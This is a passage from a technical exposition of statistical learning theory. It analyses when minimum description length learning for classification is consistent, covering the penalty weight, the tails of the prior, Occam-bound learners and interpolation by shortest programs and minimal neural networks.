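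For λ of 1 or more, overfitting is always tempered. If the best rule beats chance, the learner also does in the limit, though perhaps only barely. With L* = 0.4 and λ = 1, the limiting error can be 0.490. Learning theorists call this kind of guarantee weak learning, because the learner's rule has some predictive value but may be much worse than the best rule.

For λ below 1, overfitting is tempered only if H(L*) is less than λ. This means the best rule's risk L* must be below 0.110 at λ = 0.5 and below 0.013 at λ = 0.1. If the best rule errs on 10% of cases, the learner stays better than chance for any λ above 0.469.

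This threshold comes from how many bits it takes to memorize the labels. A rule whose predictions are coin tosses fits all n labels in the sample with probability 2^-n, so naming a rule that does takes about n bits, as many as listing the labels. The weight λ multiplies the length of a rule's name but not the length of its list of errors. Memorizing therefore adds λ bits per case to the total the learner minimizes, while the good rule adds H(L*) bits per case for its errors. At λ = 1 the good rule has the smaller total whenever L* is below 1/2, because H(L*) is then less than 1. Once λ is below H(L*), the learner prefers memorizing the labels to the good rule.

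A learner with λ below 1 can also prefer a bad rule when the noise is truly random. Suppose the labels are the predictions of h₀ with a constant 10% noise, and each bad rule disagrees with h₀ on a random fraction d of inputs. Naming the first bad rule that fits the whole sample takes about H(0.1) + KL(0.1‖d) bits per case, as in the earlier calculation for constant noise. At λ = 1 this is never less than the good rule's H(0.1). But with λ = 0.9 and d = 0.19, the bad rule's penalized length is 0.9 × (0.469 + 0.044) = 0.462 bits per case, which is less than the good rule's 0.469. The learner therefore prefers a rule with a risk of 0.252, even though the problem is well-specified.

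As λ approaches 1 from below, the highest risk this argument produces falls towards 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. At λ = 1, Barron and Cover's theorem applies and the limiting error on any single problem of this kind is 0.1. Zhu and Srebro ask whether the limiting error in the well-specified case is discontinuous at λ = 1, and this calculation suggests that it is for single problems.

### When the penalty weight shrinks to zero

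The worst limiting error tends to 1 as λ tends to 0. Zhu and Srebro prove that if λ is zero from the start or shrinks to zero as the sample grows, however slowly, then for any L* strictly between 0 and 1/2 and any L′ below 1 there is a source on which the learner's risk converges to L′. A learner with λ = 0 uses the length of names only to break ties, so it outputs the shortest rule that fits the sample perfectly, if one exists.

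The proof uses the same independent bits with L′ close to 1, such as 0.99. Each bad rule is then wrong on 99 cases out of 100, and the chance that a given one fits m cases perfectly is 1 in 100^m. The list is infinite, so some bad rule fits them all. Naming it takes about 6.64 bits per case, far more than the one bit per case needed to write out the labels. But the learner multiplies this length by λ, so the weighted length per case tends to 0 if λ does. Listing the good rule's errors still takes H(L*) bits per case, so the good rule's total eventually exceeds the bad rule's.

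The same calculation shows that this can happen even if λ does not go to zero. If L* = 0.1, the learner chooses the rule that is wrong 99% of the time at any fixed λ below about 0.07. Someone who knew about the problem could reverse the rule's predictions and be right 99% of the time. The learner doesn't reverse them because the rule makes no errors on the sample. Requiring a training error of at most 1/2 doesn't help, for the same reason.

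This result depends on noise and on the prior. If L* is 0, the good rule has no errors to list, so its total is a fixed number of bits, and the formulas give a limiting error of 0 for every positive λ. Some priors also limit the error at λ = 0. Manoj and Srebro prove in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length* (2023) that overfitting is tempered when a rule's description length is the length of its shortest program.

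### When the best rule is almost perfect

For every fixed λ, the worst limiting error tends to 0 as L* does. It does so more slowly than L*, however, so the ratio between them has no upper limit. At λ = 1 and small L*, the worst limiting error is approximately

L*·(ln(1/L*) + 1)

The logarithm comes from the entropy. In a sample of a million cases, a rule with a risk of one in a thousand makes about 1,000 errors, and locating each one takes more than 11 bits. If the risk is one in a million, locating an error takes more than 21 bits. As the good rule's errors become rarer, each takes more bits to locate, so a bad rule that fits the sample by luck can have more expected errors for each error of the good rule and still match its total description length.

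| L* | Ratio at λ = 1 | Ratio at λ = 2 | Ratio at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.001 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.000001 | 14.8 | 7.4 | 1.9 |

The ratio of the learner's error rate to the best rule's grows slowly as the best rule's error rate falls, and it grows more slowly under a heavier penalty. At λ = 10, the learner's error rate stays below twice the best rule's even when the best rule errs only once in a million cases. At λ = 1, it can be almost fifteen times as high for the same best rule, though that is still only about one error in 67,000 cases.

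## How fast may the penalty fade if the learner is to converge?

With any fixed λ, the learner's error can stay above L*, so a consistent learner has to raise λ as the sample grows. Zhu and Srebro prove that the error converges to L* if λ grows without bound but more slowly than m/log m, provided that h* has positive prior weight and beats chance. (Their introduction misprints the upper limit as log m/m.) The weight per example, λ/m, must go to zero more slowly than 1/m but faster than 1/log m. Plain MDL's weight is 1/m, which fades just too fast. Setting λ to log m, √m or m^(3/4) satisfies both limits.

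A growing λ works because it increases the penalty on rules that fit the sample by luck. Suppose the sample has m cases and a long list of rules all have a risk of 0.1 and err independently. To find one whose training error is lower than its risk by δ, the learner has to go far enough down the list to add about 8δ²m bits to the rule's name. This adds λ·8δ²m to the score, while the lower training error removes about 3.2δm bits from the list of errors. Because the penalty grows with the square of δ and the reduction grows only in proportion to δ, the net reduction is largest when δ is about 0.2/λ. At λ = 25, that δ is 0.008 and the net reduction is about 0.013 bits per case. A reduction that small lets a bad rule beat the best one only if the bad rule's risk is within about 0.004 of L*, which matches the excess of 0.1/λ noted for fixed penalty weights.

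### A learner that minimises a bound on the risk

Grünwald and Langford contrast plain MDL with a learner that is consistent on every source, including their counterexample. It outputs the rule with the lowest value of

L_S(h) + √((ln 1/π(h) + ln m)/(2m))

This expression is a form of the Occam's razor bound, which Blumer and colleagues published in 1987. The proof of consistency starts like the analysis of fixed λ, but uses a simpler tail bound. The risk of a single rule exceeds its training error by t or more with probability at most e^(−2mt²). Setting this bound to π(h)/m for each rule and solving for t gives the square root above, so with probability at least 1 − 1/m, no rule on the list has risk above its value of the expression.

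Let ĥ be the learner's output. Its risk is then at most its own value of the expression, which is no higher than the value for h*. The training error of h* exceeds L* by more than √(ln m/(2m)) with probability at most 1/m. With probability at least 1 − 2/m, therefore,

L(ĥ) ≤ L* + √((ln 1/π(h*) + ln m)/(2m)) + √(ln m/(2m))

Both square roots go to zero as the number of cases grows. If π(h*) = 0.1, the excess risk is at most 0.046 at 10,000 cases and 0.0055 at a million. If no rule on the list attains L*, the same argument works with any rule whose risk is close to L*.

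The proof assumes only that the cases are independent and nothing about where the errors fall, so the result holds even under misspecification. In the counterexample with 1,000 cases, a typical bad rule that fits perfectly takes 417 bits to name. Its training error is 0, but the square-root penalty adds 0.385. The good rule has a training error of about 0.1 and a penalty of 0.068, for a total of 0.168, so the learner outputs it.

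This learner uses Vapnik's principle of structural risk minimisation. It chooses the hypothesis that minimises the sum of the training error and a bound on how far that error may fall below the risk. Zhu and Srebro use a version with the simpler penalty √(|h|/m). With high probability, the learned hypothesis has risk within a constant times √(|h*|/m) of L*.

### Why the square root corresponds to λ near √m

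Multiplying the Occam-bound expression by m turns it into a count of training errors plus a penalty:

m·L_S(h) + √(m(ln 1/π(h) + ln m)/2)

The square-root penalty is not proportional to description length, but the two learners can be compared by how many extra training errors each accepts to shorten a rule by one bit. With 10,000 cases and a rule of prior weight 0.1, one more bit raises the square-root penalty by about 7.2 errors. In the two-part score, one more bit adds λ, and one more training error adds log((1 − p)/p) bits when the training error is p. At p = 0.1 that is 3.17 bits, so one bit of description length is worth λ/3.17 errors. The two learners therefore make the same trade when λ is about 23. Plain MDL, with λ = 1, accepts only about a third of an error to save a bit.

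The matching λ grows like √m, apart from a logarithm. At a million cases it is about 193.

The match holds only near one name length, because each extra bit adds less to the square-root penalty as names get longer but always adds the same amount to the two-part score. For a rule with a 100-bit name, still at 10,000 cases, one more bit raises the square-root penalty by the equivalent of 2.8 errors, which corresponds to a λ of about 9.

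### The best penalty weight for a given sample

For any λ above 1, Zhu and Srebro bound the amount by which the expected risk exceeds L* by a constant times

(1/(1 − 2L*)) · { 1/λ + λ(|h*| + log m)/m + √(log³m/m) }

The constant is the same for all sources and priors. The term 1/λ is the cost of penalising too little, which lets lucky rules in. The term λ(|h*| + log m)/m is the cost of penalising too much, since the learner also charges h* for its name. The two are equal, and their sum is smallest, at

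λ = √(m/(|h*| + log m))

For 10,000 cases and a best rule with a 3.3-bit name, |h*| + log m is 16.6 and the best λ is about 25.

| λ | 1/λ | λ × 16.6/10,000 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.008 | 0.208 |
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.042 | 0.082 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.166 | 0.176 |
| 750 | 0.001 | 1.245 | 1.246 |

λ does not have to be chosen precisely, because doubling or halving its best value raises the sum by only a quarter. With λ of order √m, the excess risk shrinks like 1/√m, ignoring logarithmic factors. Zhu and colleagues find the same range and order for learners that spread their choice over many rules.

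These figures help compare values of λ but don't predict the risk. The bound's third term, which does not depend on λ, is 0.48 at 10,000 cases, so the bound guarantees nothing at that size. This term comes from a cautious estimate of how much the entropy of h*'s training error varies from sample to sample. When L* = 0.1, the actual variation is about 0.01 bits. The 1/λ term is also cautious, at about ten times the exact excess when L* = 0.1.

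In practice, the best λ is hard to choose because it depends on |h*|, which the learner doesn't know. If h* had a 1,000-bit name, the best λ at 10,000 cases would be about 3. A learner that sets λ = √m whatever the length of h* still converges, but its penalty on h* grows in proportion to |h*|. The Occam-bound learner has no λ to set, and the bound on its excess risk grows only with the square root of |h*|. For a best rule with a 100-bit name, that bound is 0.084 at 10,000 cases.

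### When the penalty is too heavy

Once λ exceeds about 10m, the learner can stay near chance forever. Zhu and Srebro show this with only two rules, a good one with prior weight 0.1 and a bad one with 0.9, so their names take 3.32 and 0.15 bits. With 10,000 cases and λ = 100,000, the names add about 332,000 bits to the good rule's score and 15,000 to the bad rule's. Listing the errors takes at most 10,000 bits, so the learner outputs the bad rule even if it errs on 49% of cases and the good rule never errs. As in the earlier example with λ = m/10, more data doesn't help. This is underfitting, in which the learner follows the prior and ignores the data.

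The factor of 10 is larger than necessary. The names differ in length by log 9, or 3.17 bits, and the entropies differ by at most one bit per case, so the same two rules cause the failure whenever λ is above about 0.32m. If L* is 0.1, a λ of 0.17m is enough. Smaller multiples of m raise the risk less but still prevent consistency. At λ = m/100, the learner prefers the bad rule as long as its risk is below about 0.110, even though a rule with a risk of 0.1 is available.

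Zhu and Srebro leave the range between m/log m and 10m unresolved. At 10,000 cases, m/log m is about 750. They trace the logarithm to the tail bound in their proof and do not know whether a better proof could avoid it.

A cruder argument appears to avoid it. The output ĥ has a score no higher than that of h*, and listing errors takes at most m bits, so

|ĥ| ≤ |h*| + m/λ

By Kraft's inequality, at most 2^(|h*| + m/λ) rules have names of at most |h*| + m/λ bits. The tail bound from the Occam proof then keeps the training errors of all these rules within about √(0.35·(|h*|/m + 1/λ)) of their risks, plus a small allowance for the probability of failure. This bound goes to zero whenever λ grows without bound. If λ/m also goes to zero, the penalty for naming h* becomes negligible per case, so neither the training error of ĥ nor its risk can stay above L*.

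If this argument is right, the learner is consistent for every λ that grows without bound but more slowly than m, and it stops being consistent once λ is proportional to m. The argument gives a weaker rate than Zhu and Srebro's, because its bound on the excess risk contains 1/√λ where theirs contains 1/λ.

### What the heavier penalty costs

On noise-free problems, plain MDL learns faster than a learner with λ = √m. Suppose h* never errs and has a 20-bit name. A rule with two training errors on 10,000 cases needs about 26 bits just to list the errors, so plain MDL outputs a rule with at most one error and a name of at most 20 bits. With probability above 99%, that rule's risk is below 0.2%. In general, the risk falls about as fast as |h*|/m.

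At λ = √m = 100, h* scores 2,000 bits. A rule with a 3.3-bit name that errs on 2% of cases scores about 1,740, so the learner chooses it over h*, which makes no errors. Plain MDL typically needs about 1,000 cases to switch from a 3.3-bit rule with a risk of 0.2% to h*, while a learner with λ = √m needs about 640,000.

The square-root penalty has a similar weakness. For the 20-bit rule without errors, the Occam-bound expression is 0.034 at 10,000 cases, although the true risk is 0. Grünwald and Langford describe their version as suboptimal but sufficient for the proof, and they cite sharper ones by McAllester. One option is the bound on KL(L_S(h)‖L(h)) from the analysis of fixed λ. A learner can compute the highest risk this bound allows for each rule and output the rule with the lowest. With a failure probability of 1/m, the allowed risk is 0.33% for the 20-bit rule and about 12% for a rule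 with a 3.3-bit name and 10% training errors. The same proof of consistency applies. This learner gets the fast rate when the best rule is perfect and the slower rate when it is not, without needing to be told which is the case.

If λ grows with the sample size, the score is also no longer the length of a message in a single code chosen in advance. At λ = 25 the score is still a message length, but in a code where every name is 25 times as long. The designer can shorten this code by cutting the same number of bits from every name, which doesn't change the learner's choice. With the prior that Zhu and Srebro use in their examples, the shortened code gives h₀ and the first bad rule names of about one bit each. Rule number 1,000 has a 333-bit name, compared with 16.6 bits under the original prior. At a million cases the best λ is about 207, and the same rule needs about 2,750 bits.

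The learner also stops choosing the shortest description. In Grünwald and Langford's counterexample with 10,000 cases, a bad rule describes the labels in about 660 fewer bits than h₀, but a learner with λ = 25 still chooses h₀, the better rule.

### Barron's and Yamanishi's earlier criteria

Corrections of this kind are older than the counterexample. Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, restates a theorem from his 1990 paper on complexity regularisation. The hypotheses there are functions that predict a number, and the learner minimises

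(average squared error on the sample) + λ|h|/m

with |h| in nats. The first part of the score is the loss the user cares about, where MDL has a code length that depends on assumptions about the noise. The theorem sets the penalty by the worst the loss can do. If all labels and predictions lie in a known interval of length b, then λ must exceed 5b²/3. An MDL learner that assumes Gaussian errors with variance σ² would use λ = 2σ². With a range of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, that is 0.02, while the theorem requires more than 1.67. Barron did not know whether the guarantee survives at the smaller value when the errors are not Gaussian.

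The guarantee compares the output with the regression function, which gives the average label for each input. The expected squared distance between the two is at most a fixed multiple of

min over h of { squared distance from h to the regression function + λ|h|/m }

which is the index of resolvability with squared distance in place of KL divergence. The multiple is 7 at λ = 2b² and 2.5 at λ = 3b². It does no harm when the list contains ever better approximations to the regression function, as in Barron's application to neural networks, because the minimum then goes to zero.

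With a fixed list of classification rules, the minimum error may stay positive, and a constant λ is then not enough for consistency. When rules and labels are 0 or 1, squared error is the error rate. At λ = 2, each bit in a rule's name counts as much as 1.4 training errors at every sample size, about four times as much as under plain MDL with 10% errors. On the source with independent errors from the analysis of fixed λ, a learner with this criterion can still end up with a risk of 12.4% when a rule with 10% risk is available. The learner is therefore not consistent, although its risk is far below the 27.8% of plain MDL.

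*The Minimum L-Complexity Algorithm and Its Applications to Learning Non-Parametric Rules* (Yamanishi, 1994) extended MDL to real-valued hypotheses and general loss functions, and related the result to both Barron's criterion and structural risk minimisation. *A decision-theoretic extension of stochastic complexity and its applications to learning* (Yamanishi, 1998) similarly extended stochastic complexity, Rissanen's measure of the information in a data sequence relative to a class of distributions, which uses the logarithmic loss associated with data compression. The extension applies both to predicting one case at a time and to learning from a complete sample.

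According to Grünwald and Langford, Barron's 1990 paper and Yamanishi's 1998 paper introduced modified criteria that cover classification error, and proved consistency and rates of convergence. Grünwald and Langford infer that Barron and Yamanishi must have known that the unmodified method is not consistent for classification, though neither had stated and proved it.

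## How much depends on the prior over hypotheses?

Raising λ with the sample size makes the learner consistent, but its score is then no longer the length of a message in a single code fixed in advance. Changing the prior instead keeps plain MDL. Giving the best rule more weight barely helps. Making the rules' names grow longer at a faster rate down the list can restore consistency, but the learner then depends heavily on the order of the list.

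### More weight on the best rule

In Grünwald and Langford's example, the good rule is wrong on 10% of cases and the bad ones on 20%. Suppose the designer raises the good rule's weight from 0.1 to 0.999999, leaving the bad rules to share the remaining millionth. Each bad rule's codeword gets roughly 20 bits longer, and the good rule's codeword shrinks to almost nothing. But a bad rule that fits the sample gains 0.069 bits on the good rule with each additional case, so it typically overtakes the good rule at about 570 cases instead of about 180. To delay this until a million cases, the bad rules' combined weight would have to be about 2^(−69,000).

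Under a continuous prior no single rule has positive weight, so a group of good rules has to take the place of the best rule. Zhu and colleagues study a learner that outputs a weighted group of rules and is penalized for how far its weights depart from the prior. The penalty for competing with a group that holds 1% of the prior weight is log 100, or 6.6 bits. This is again a fixed number, and the worst limiting errors are the same as for a list of rules.

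The learner also fails when the prior is accurate, in the sense that each rule's weight equals its probability of being the best. This need not contradict Doob's theorem from the 1940s that Bayesian inference finds the truth under very weak conditions. As Barron, Schervish and Wasserman (1999) point out in *The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems*, the theorem allows failure on any set of sources to which the prior gives probability zero, and it does not identify that set. For example, if a prior puts all its weight on one distribution, the theorem holds, but inference fails for every other distribution.

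The learner's prior gives probability zero to every source in Grünwald and Langford's example, even though its prior over rules matches how often each rule is best. The learner combines that prior with a prior on noise rates, and every pair of a rule and a constant rate describes a source whose cases are all equally noisy, whereas Grünwald and Langford's sources mix easy and hard cases.

### The tail

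The proof does need a condition on the prior's tail, which is the weight it gives to rules far down the list. Grünwald and Langford require that

log 1/π(h_k) ≤ log k + o(log k)

where o(log k) stands for terms that become negligible compared with log k. If the rules are in order of decreasing weight, no prior can make the k-th name shorter than log k bits, because the first k weights are all at least π(h_k) and add up to at most 1. So the condition says that names far down the list are about as short as any code allows.

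One example prior sorts the rules into groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Group a gets a total weight of 1/(a(a + 1)), which its members share equally. Rule 1,000 then takes 15.8 bits to name, and rule 1,000,000 takes 27.7. Rissanen's universal code for the whole numbers also meets the condition.

MDL theory recommends these codes when the hypotheses have no natural grouping. A designer with no reason to favour one rule over another should let the names lengthen as slowly as possible, so that no rule is at a great disadvantage. Grünwald and Langford's theorem covers exactly these codes.

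The tail of the prior determines how many bits are needed to encode a bad rule that fits the sample by chance. If the probability of such a fit is 2^(−n), the rule's code length is only about n bits under a heavy-tailed prior and longer under a prior with a lighter tail.

### Twice the price, or ten times

Suppose the code uses d·log k bits for the k-th rule, for some fixed d above 1. The earlier sections' code of 2 log k + 1 bits is an example with d = 2. Grünwald and Langford show that their argument still works if the bad rules' risk is below H(μ)/(2d), where μ is the good rule's risk. With μ = 0.1 and d = 2, the limit is 0.117, down from 0.234. If μ is above about 0.156, the limit is less than μ and the argument no longer works. For the argument to work at d = 5, the good rule must err on fewer than about one case in 380, and at d = 10 on fewer than about one in 386,000.

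That suggests that a moderately light tail protects the learner unless the best rule is nearly perfect. The source with independent errors, which Zhu and Srebro use to find the exact worst case for each λ, leads to a different conclusion. If a prior gives a rule's name a length of d·log k, the name adds λ·d·log k to the score. A heavy-tailed prior with penalty weight λ·d would add the same amount, so the lighter tail has the same effect as multiplying λ by d. Neither paper states this equivalence.

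The worst limiting errors for fixed λ then carry over. When the best rule has risk 0.1, plain MDL can have a limiting error of 0.278 under a heavy-tailed prior, 0.166 when d = 2 and 0.110 when d = 10. No fixed λ makes the learner consistent, so no finite d does either, for any best-rule risk between 0 and one half. Zhu and Srebro's upper bound also carries over, because weights proportional to k^(−(1+ε)) have a finite sum for any ε above 0, so the worst-case figures above are exact for these priors.

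By Zhang's bound, the code with 2 log k + 1 bits is light-tailed enough to give plain MDL a uniform rate of convergence on well-specified problems. When the model is misspecified, this code makes MDL's failures less severe but does not rule them out.

### A tail light enough to be safe

Plain MDL is consistent on every source if the number of rules with codewords short enough for it to select grows slower than exponentially with the sample size. Let N(b) be the number of rules with codewords of at most b bits. By Kraft's inequality, N(b) is at most 2^b. The condition holds if log N(b)/b tends to zero as b grows.

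The proof first limits which rules the learner can output. Listing errors takes at most m bits, as in the previous section, so at λ = 1 the name of the learner's output ĥ takes at most |h*| + m bits.

That leaves N(|h*| + m) candidates. By Hoeffding's inequality, the training error of a rule fixed in advance differs from its risk by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−2mt²). The probability that this happens to any candidate is at most the sum,

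2·N(|h*| + m)·e^(−2mt²)

If N grows slower than exponentially, the second factor eventually outweighs it for any t above 0. In a large sample, all the candidates then have training errors close to their risks, so none can look much better than it is by chance.

The rest compares two scores. Since ĥ scores no higher than h*,

H(L_S(ĥ)) ≤ H(L_S(h*)) + (|h*| + log(m + 1))/m

The last term vanishes. The learner only accepts training errors of at most one half, and entropy increases with the error over that range, so the training error of ĥ cannot stay above L*, and neither can its risk.

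The prior π(h_k) = 2^(−k) passes easily. Rule number k has a k-bit name, so N(b) = b. If there are 10,000 cases and h* is the tenth rule, the learner has 10,010 candidates. With probability 99%, every candidate's training error is within 0.027 of its risk. If L* is 0.1, the learner's risk is then at most about 0.155.

The learner also succeeds with much heavier tails. If naming rule k takes (log k)² + 1 bits, about 2^100 rules have names short enough to compete at 10,000 cases, a tiny fraction of the 2^10,000 or so that could compete under a prior with still heavier tails. The training errors of all 2^100 rules stay within about 0.061 of their risks. When N(b), the number of rules with names of at most b bits, instead grows like 2^(b/d), naming the k-th rule takes about d·log k bits and the learner can fail. The border therefore lies between exponential growth and anything slower.

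A finite VC dimension has the same effect. If a list has VC dimension D, its rules can label m inputs in at most (em/D)^D different ways, even when the list is infinite. For D = 10 and 10,000 inputs, that is about 2^114 of the 2^10,000 possible labellings. Rules that agree on every input in the sample count as one, so the union bound again has few terms and the prior's tail doesn't matter. The full proof needs a second, imaginary sample to make this precise. When the list has infinite VC dimension, as in the counterexamples, the counting criterion protects the learner by ensuring that most rules have descriptions too long to be chosen at any given sample size.

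### The order of the list

With a light-tailed prior, the designer must decide which rules come early. Suppose rule number 1 errs on 20% of cases and rule number 1,000,000 errs on 10%. The later rule saves 0.253 bits per case in encoding the errors, but MDL prefers it only once the total savings exceed the extra bits needed to name it. The last columns of the table compare these two rules alone and show whether plain MDL is consistent on every source.

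| Bits for rule number k | Rule 1,000 | Rule 1,000,000 | Cases until rule 1,000,000 wins | Always consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About log k (the grouped prior) | 16 | 28 | 110 | No |
| 2 log k + 1 | 21 | 41 | 160 | No |
| (log k)² + 1 | 100 | 398 | 1,600 | Yes |
| k | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 4 million | Yes |

Under the grouped prior, moving a rule twice as far down the list adds only about one bit to its codeword, so the order matters little. Under the last prior, each place further down adds a bit, so two designers who put the same million rules in different orders would have learners that behave differently for millions of cases.

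Some hypotheses have a natural ranking. Markov chains of order 1 include those of order 0, so chains with shorter memories come first. A list of unrelated rules, such as one per stock picker, has no natural ranking, so the designer has to choose between a prior that treats the rules nearly alike and can mislead the learner forever, and one that protects the learner by ranking the rules arbitrarily.

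The ranking can be fairly mild, though. The prior with a code length of (log k)² + 1 bits needs about 1,600 cases in this comparison. Keeping the grouped prior and setting λ = √m, the repair from the previous section, needs about 11,000.

### The prior on the noise rate

Plain MDL fits a noise rate to each rule, but some older versions of MDL for classification fix a single rate in advance, such as 1/3. Grünwald and Langford note that a form of their theorem still holds with a fixed rate, and that the gap can become larger or smaller depending on the rate.

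The argument for fixed λ gives the size of the effect. With an assumed rate θ, each training error adds c = log((1 − θ)/θ) bits to the score. The best score per case that a lucky rule with risk q can reach is the minimum over p of KL(p‖q) + c·p, which works out to −log(1 − q + q·2^(−c)). Setting this equal to the good rule's c·L* gives a worst limiting error of

(1 − 2^(−cL*)) / (1 − 2^(−c))

For L* = 0.1 this is 0.372 at an assumed rate of 0.01, 0.222 at the correct rate of 0.1, 0.134 at 1/3 and 0.109 at 0.45. Overstating the noise level therefore helps more than knowing it exactly. When the assumed rate is near one half, each error adds few bits to the description, so the length of a name counts for more, which has the same effect as raising λ.

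Zhu and colleagues prove that, for their learner, no fixed prior on the noise rate removes the inconsistency. Changing λ amounts to changing that prior as the sample grows.

### When the model is right

If one of the hypotheses is true, the tail of the prior stops mattering in the long run. By Barron and Cover's theorem, plain MDL eventually finds the true hypothesis under any prior that gives it positive weight and does not change with the sample size. Grünwald and Langford note that special codes then only speed up learning from small samples, whereas under misspecification the choice of prior matters even with unlimited data.

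Learning can fail in a different way on well-specified problems when the hypotheses form a continuum and no single one has positive prior probability. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) gives examples in which Bayesian estimates converge to a wrong answer although the model contains the truth. In one, which Freedman constructed in 1963, the data are whole numbers from a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4. The prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of that distribution, yet the posterior concentrates on the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4.

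Bayesian statisticians objected that nobody would use such a prior, so Diaconis and Freedman added an example with priors from the literature. The task is to estimate a quantity from repeated measurements whose errors follow an unknown symmetric distribution. The prior on the quantity is normal. The prior on the error distribution is a Dirichlet prior centered on the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. Dirichlet priors are standard and guarantee consistency in simpler problems. But for some error distributions with a main peak at zero and a smaller peak on each side, the estimate settles too high by a fixed amount about half of the time and too low by the same amount otherwise. The average of the measurements would have converged to the right value.

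This happens because, when no two measurements coincide, the estimate is essentially the one you would get by assuming Cauchy errors. Suppose every error is close to +3 or −3, with both equally common. The Cauchy likelihood is then highest at about 2.83 above or below the true value, where one cluster fits well and the other is only lightly penalized as outliers. More data sharpens both peaks but doesn't move them closer to the true value.

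Barron and colleagues (1999) attribute the failure to the prior putting too little weight near the truth. Diaconis and Freedman's prior gives positive probability to distributions that resemble the truth in a weak sense, but none to those within a finite KL divergence of it. This means that no distribution with a reasonably short description compresses the data nearly as well as the truth does. Grünwald and Langford, citing a 1998 paper by Barron, therefore find this inconsistency unsurprising from an MDL perspective. In their own example of inconsistency, the prior weight on the closest distribution can be arbitrarily near 1.

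Prior weight near the truth is not sufficient on a continuum either. The 1999 paper gives an example whose prior has such weight but also puts too much weight on densities that jump up and down frequently. For too many samples, one of these densities jumps up next to each data point and back down right after it, so it fits the sample better than the truth does. The paper's remedy resembles the counting criterion: a limited number of upper envelopes must cover all the distributions outside a set with exponentially small prior probability. According to Grünwald and Langford, Barron's 1998 example of this kind needs uncountably many distributions, because on a countable list Doob's theorem guarantees consistency for any truth that has positive weight.

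### The shortest program that fits

Zhu and Srebro's worst cases allow any prior, and they present them as a baseline that particular priors may improve on. The improvement can be large. At λ = 0, where the learner outputs the shortest-named rule without training errors, the worst limiting error over all priors is 1. Manoj and Srebro, in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, study the same learner when a rule's length is the length of its shortest computer program. If some program has a risk of L* below one half, the limiting error is at most

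1 − 2^(−H(L*))

for any source on which the same input never appears with two different labels and the inputs are not extremely hard to tell apart. With L* = 0.1 that is 0.278, which is also the worst case for plain MDL under an arbitrary prior.

In a programming language, memorizing noise never takes very many extra bits. Suppose a program for the best rule errs on a tenth of 10,000 cases. A second program has to specify which predictions to reverse. A random function that outputs 1 on a tenth of all inputs and 0 on the rest makes exactly the right corrections with probability 2^(−10,000·H(0.1)), or about 2^(−4,690). Among somewhat more than 2^4,690 such functions, one will probably work, and its index takes about 4,690 bits. The program also has to specify the collection of functions, which it can do in a fixed number of bits by describing a brute-force search for the first collection that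 has a suitable function for every possible sample. This search would take extremely long to run, but running time doesn't count toward description length.

The best rule together with its list of corrections is itself one of the candidate programs, so the shortest program that fits the sample perfectly needs no more than about H(L*) bits per case, apart from logarithmic terms. Under the worst prior, the shortest perfect rule could need 6.64 bits per case and be wrong on 99% of new ones. Manoj and Srebro prove that any learner whose output fits the sample perfectly with r bits per case has an expected risk of at most 1 − 2^(−r).

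When the noise is random, with the same rate on every input, the limit is exactly 2L*(1 − L*), or 0.18 for L* = 0.1. The corrections don't help on new inputs, where the function reverses a tenth of the predictions regardless of the noise. A program that stored the 1,000 exceptional inputs would not change predictions on new inputs, so its risk would stay at 10%. But at about 27 bits per input, it would be about 27,000 bits long, so the learner chooses the shorter program.

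Noise does less harm when it is concentrated on certain inputs. Suppose a recognizable share α of inputs has a noise rate β and the rest have none, so L* = αβ. Manoj and Srebro find a limiting error of 2αβ(1 − β). If α = 0.4 and β = 0.25, L* is 0.1 and the limiting error is 0.15. If α = 0.2 and β = 0.5, as with the spam filter that is always right on most mail and guesses on the rest, both are 0.1, so memorizing the noise adds no error.

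It is unknown whether any source can push this learner's error above 2L*(1 − L*). Manoj and Srebro expect that such a source would need a best rule with a short program and a noise pattern without one. They show that neither half of their proof can be improved on its own, so a better bound would have to use more specific properties of the shortest program.

### Small and random neural networks

No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so network size is a more practical measure of complexity. Manoj and Srebro could not cover it because their correcting program is far too slow for a network of reasonable size to simulate. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, supply the missing construction for networks with binary inputs, weights of 0 or 1, and threshold units. A fixed "teacher" network generates the labels, some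 of which are then flipped.

The main step is to construct a 14-layer network that reproduces any pattern of label flips on m inputs. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, this network needs m·H(ε) weights plus lower-order terms. Each weight is one bit, so this is close to the minimum needed to describe the flips. A larger network then fits the whole sample by running this network beside a copy of the teacher and combining their outputs in two more layers.

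A learner that outputs the network with the fewest weights among those that fit the sample, at a fixed depth of at least 16, has the same error limits as the shortest-program learner. Its limiting error is at most 1 − 2^(−H(ε)) for any pattern of noise and exactly 2ε(1 − ε) for random noise. The sample must be much larger than both the square of the number of input features and the fourth power of the number of units in the teacher, yet small enough that inputs rarely repeat. With 100 features and uniformly random inputs, the feature-count and repetition conditions require far more than about 66,000 cases and far fewer than 10^15.

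Harel and colleagues prove the same limits for a learner that draws all the weights of a large network at random until the network fits the sample, without searching for a small network. The prior probability of a function is then the probability that random weights produce it. Functions that a small network can compute have a high prior probability, because each surplus unit in the large network has a one in three chance of drawing a setting that disconnects it, and all the weights leading into that unit can then take any value. The surplus units reduce the log of the prior probability by an amount that grows with the number of units, which can be far below the sample size even if the number of weights is far above it.

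The theorem for random networks is informative only at enormous sample sizes. It requires layers wider than about m^(3/4), where m is the sample size, and its error term is roughly the number of units times the logarithm of the width, divided by m. For 16 layers, leaving out constants, the error term is about 0.5 at a trillion cases and 0.1 at 10^15. Harel and colleagues acknowledge that the required depth and width may be impractical for real data sets.

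The bounds also weaken when weights can take more values. With 16 possible values, each weight takes four bits to describe, but the construction still stores only one bit in it. The guarantee becomes 1 − 16^(−H(ε)), where ε is the fraction of wrong labels. This is better than chance only if ε is below about 4.2%.

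## Does averaging over hypotheses, as Bayesian inference does, avoid the failure?

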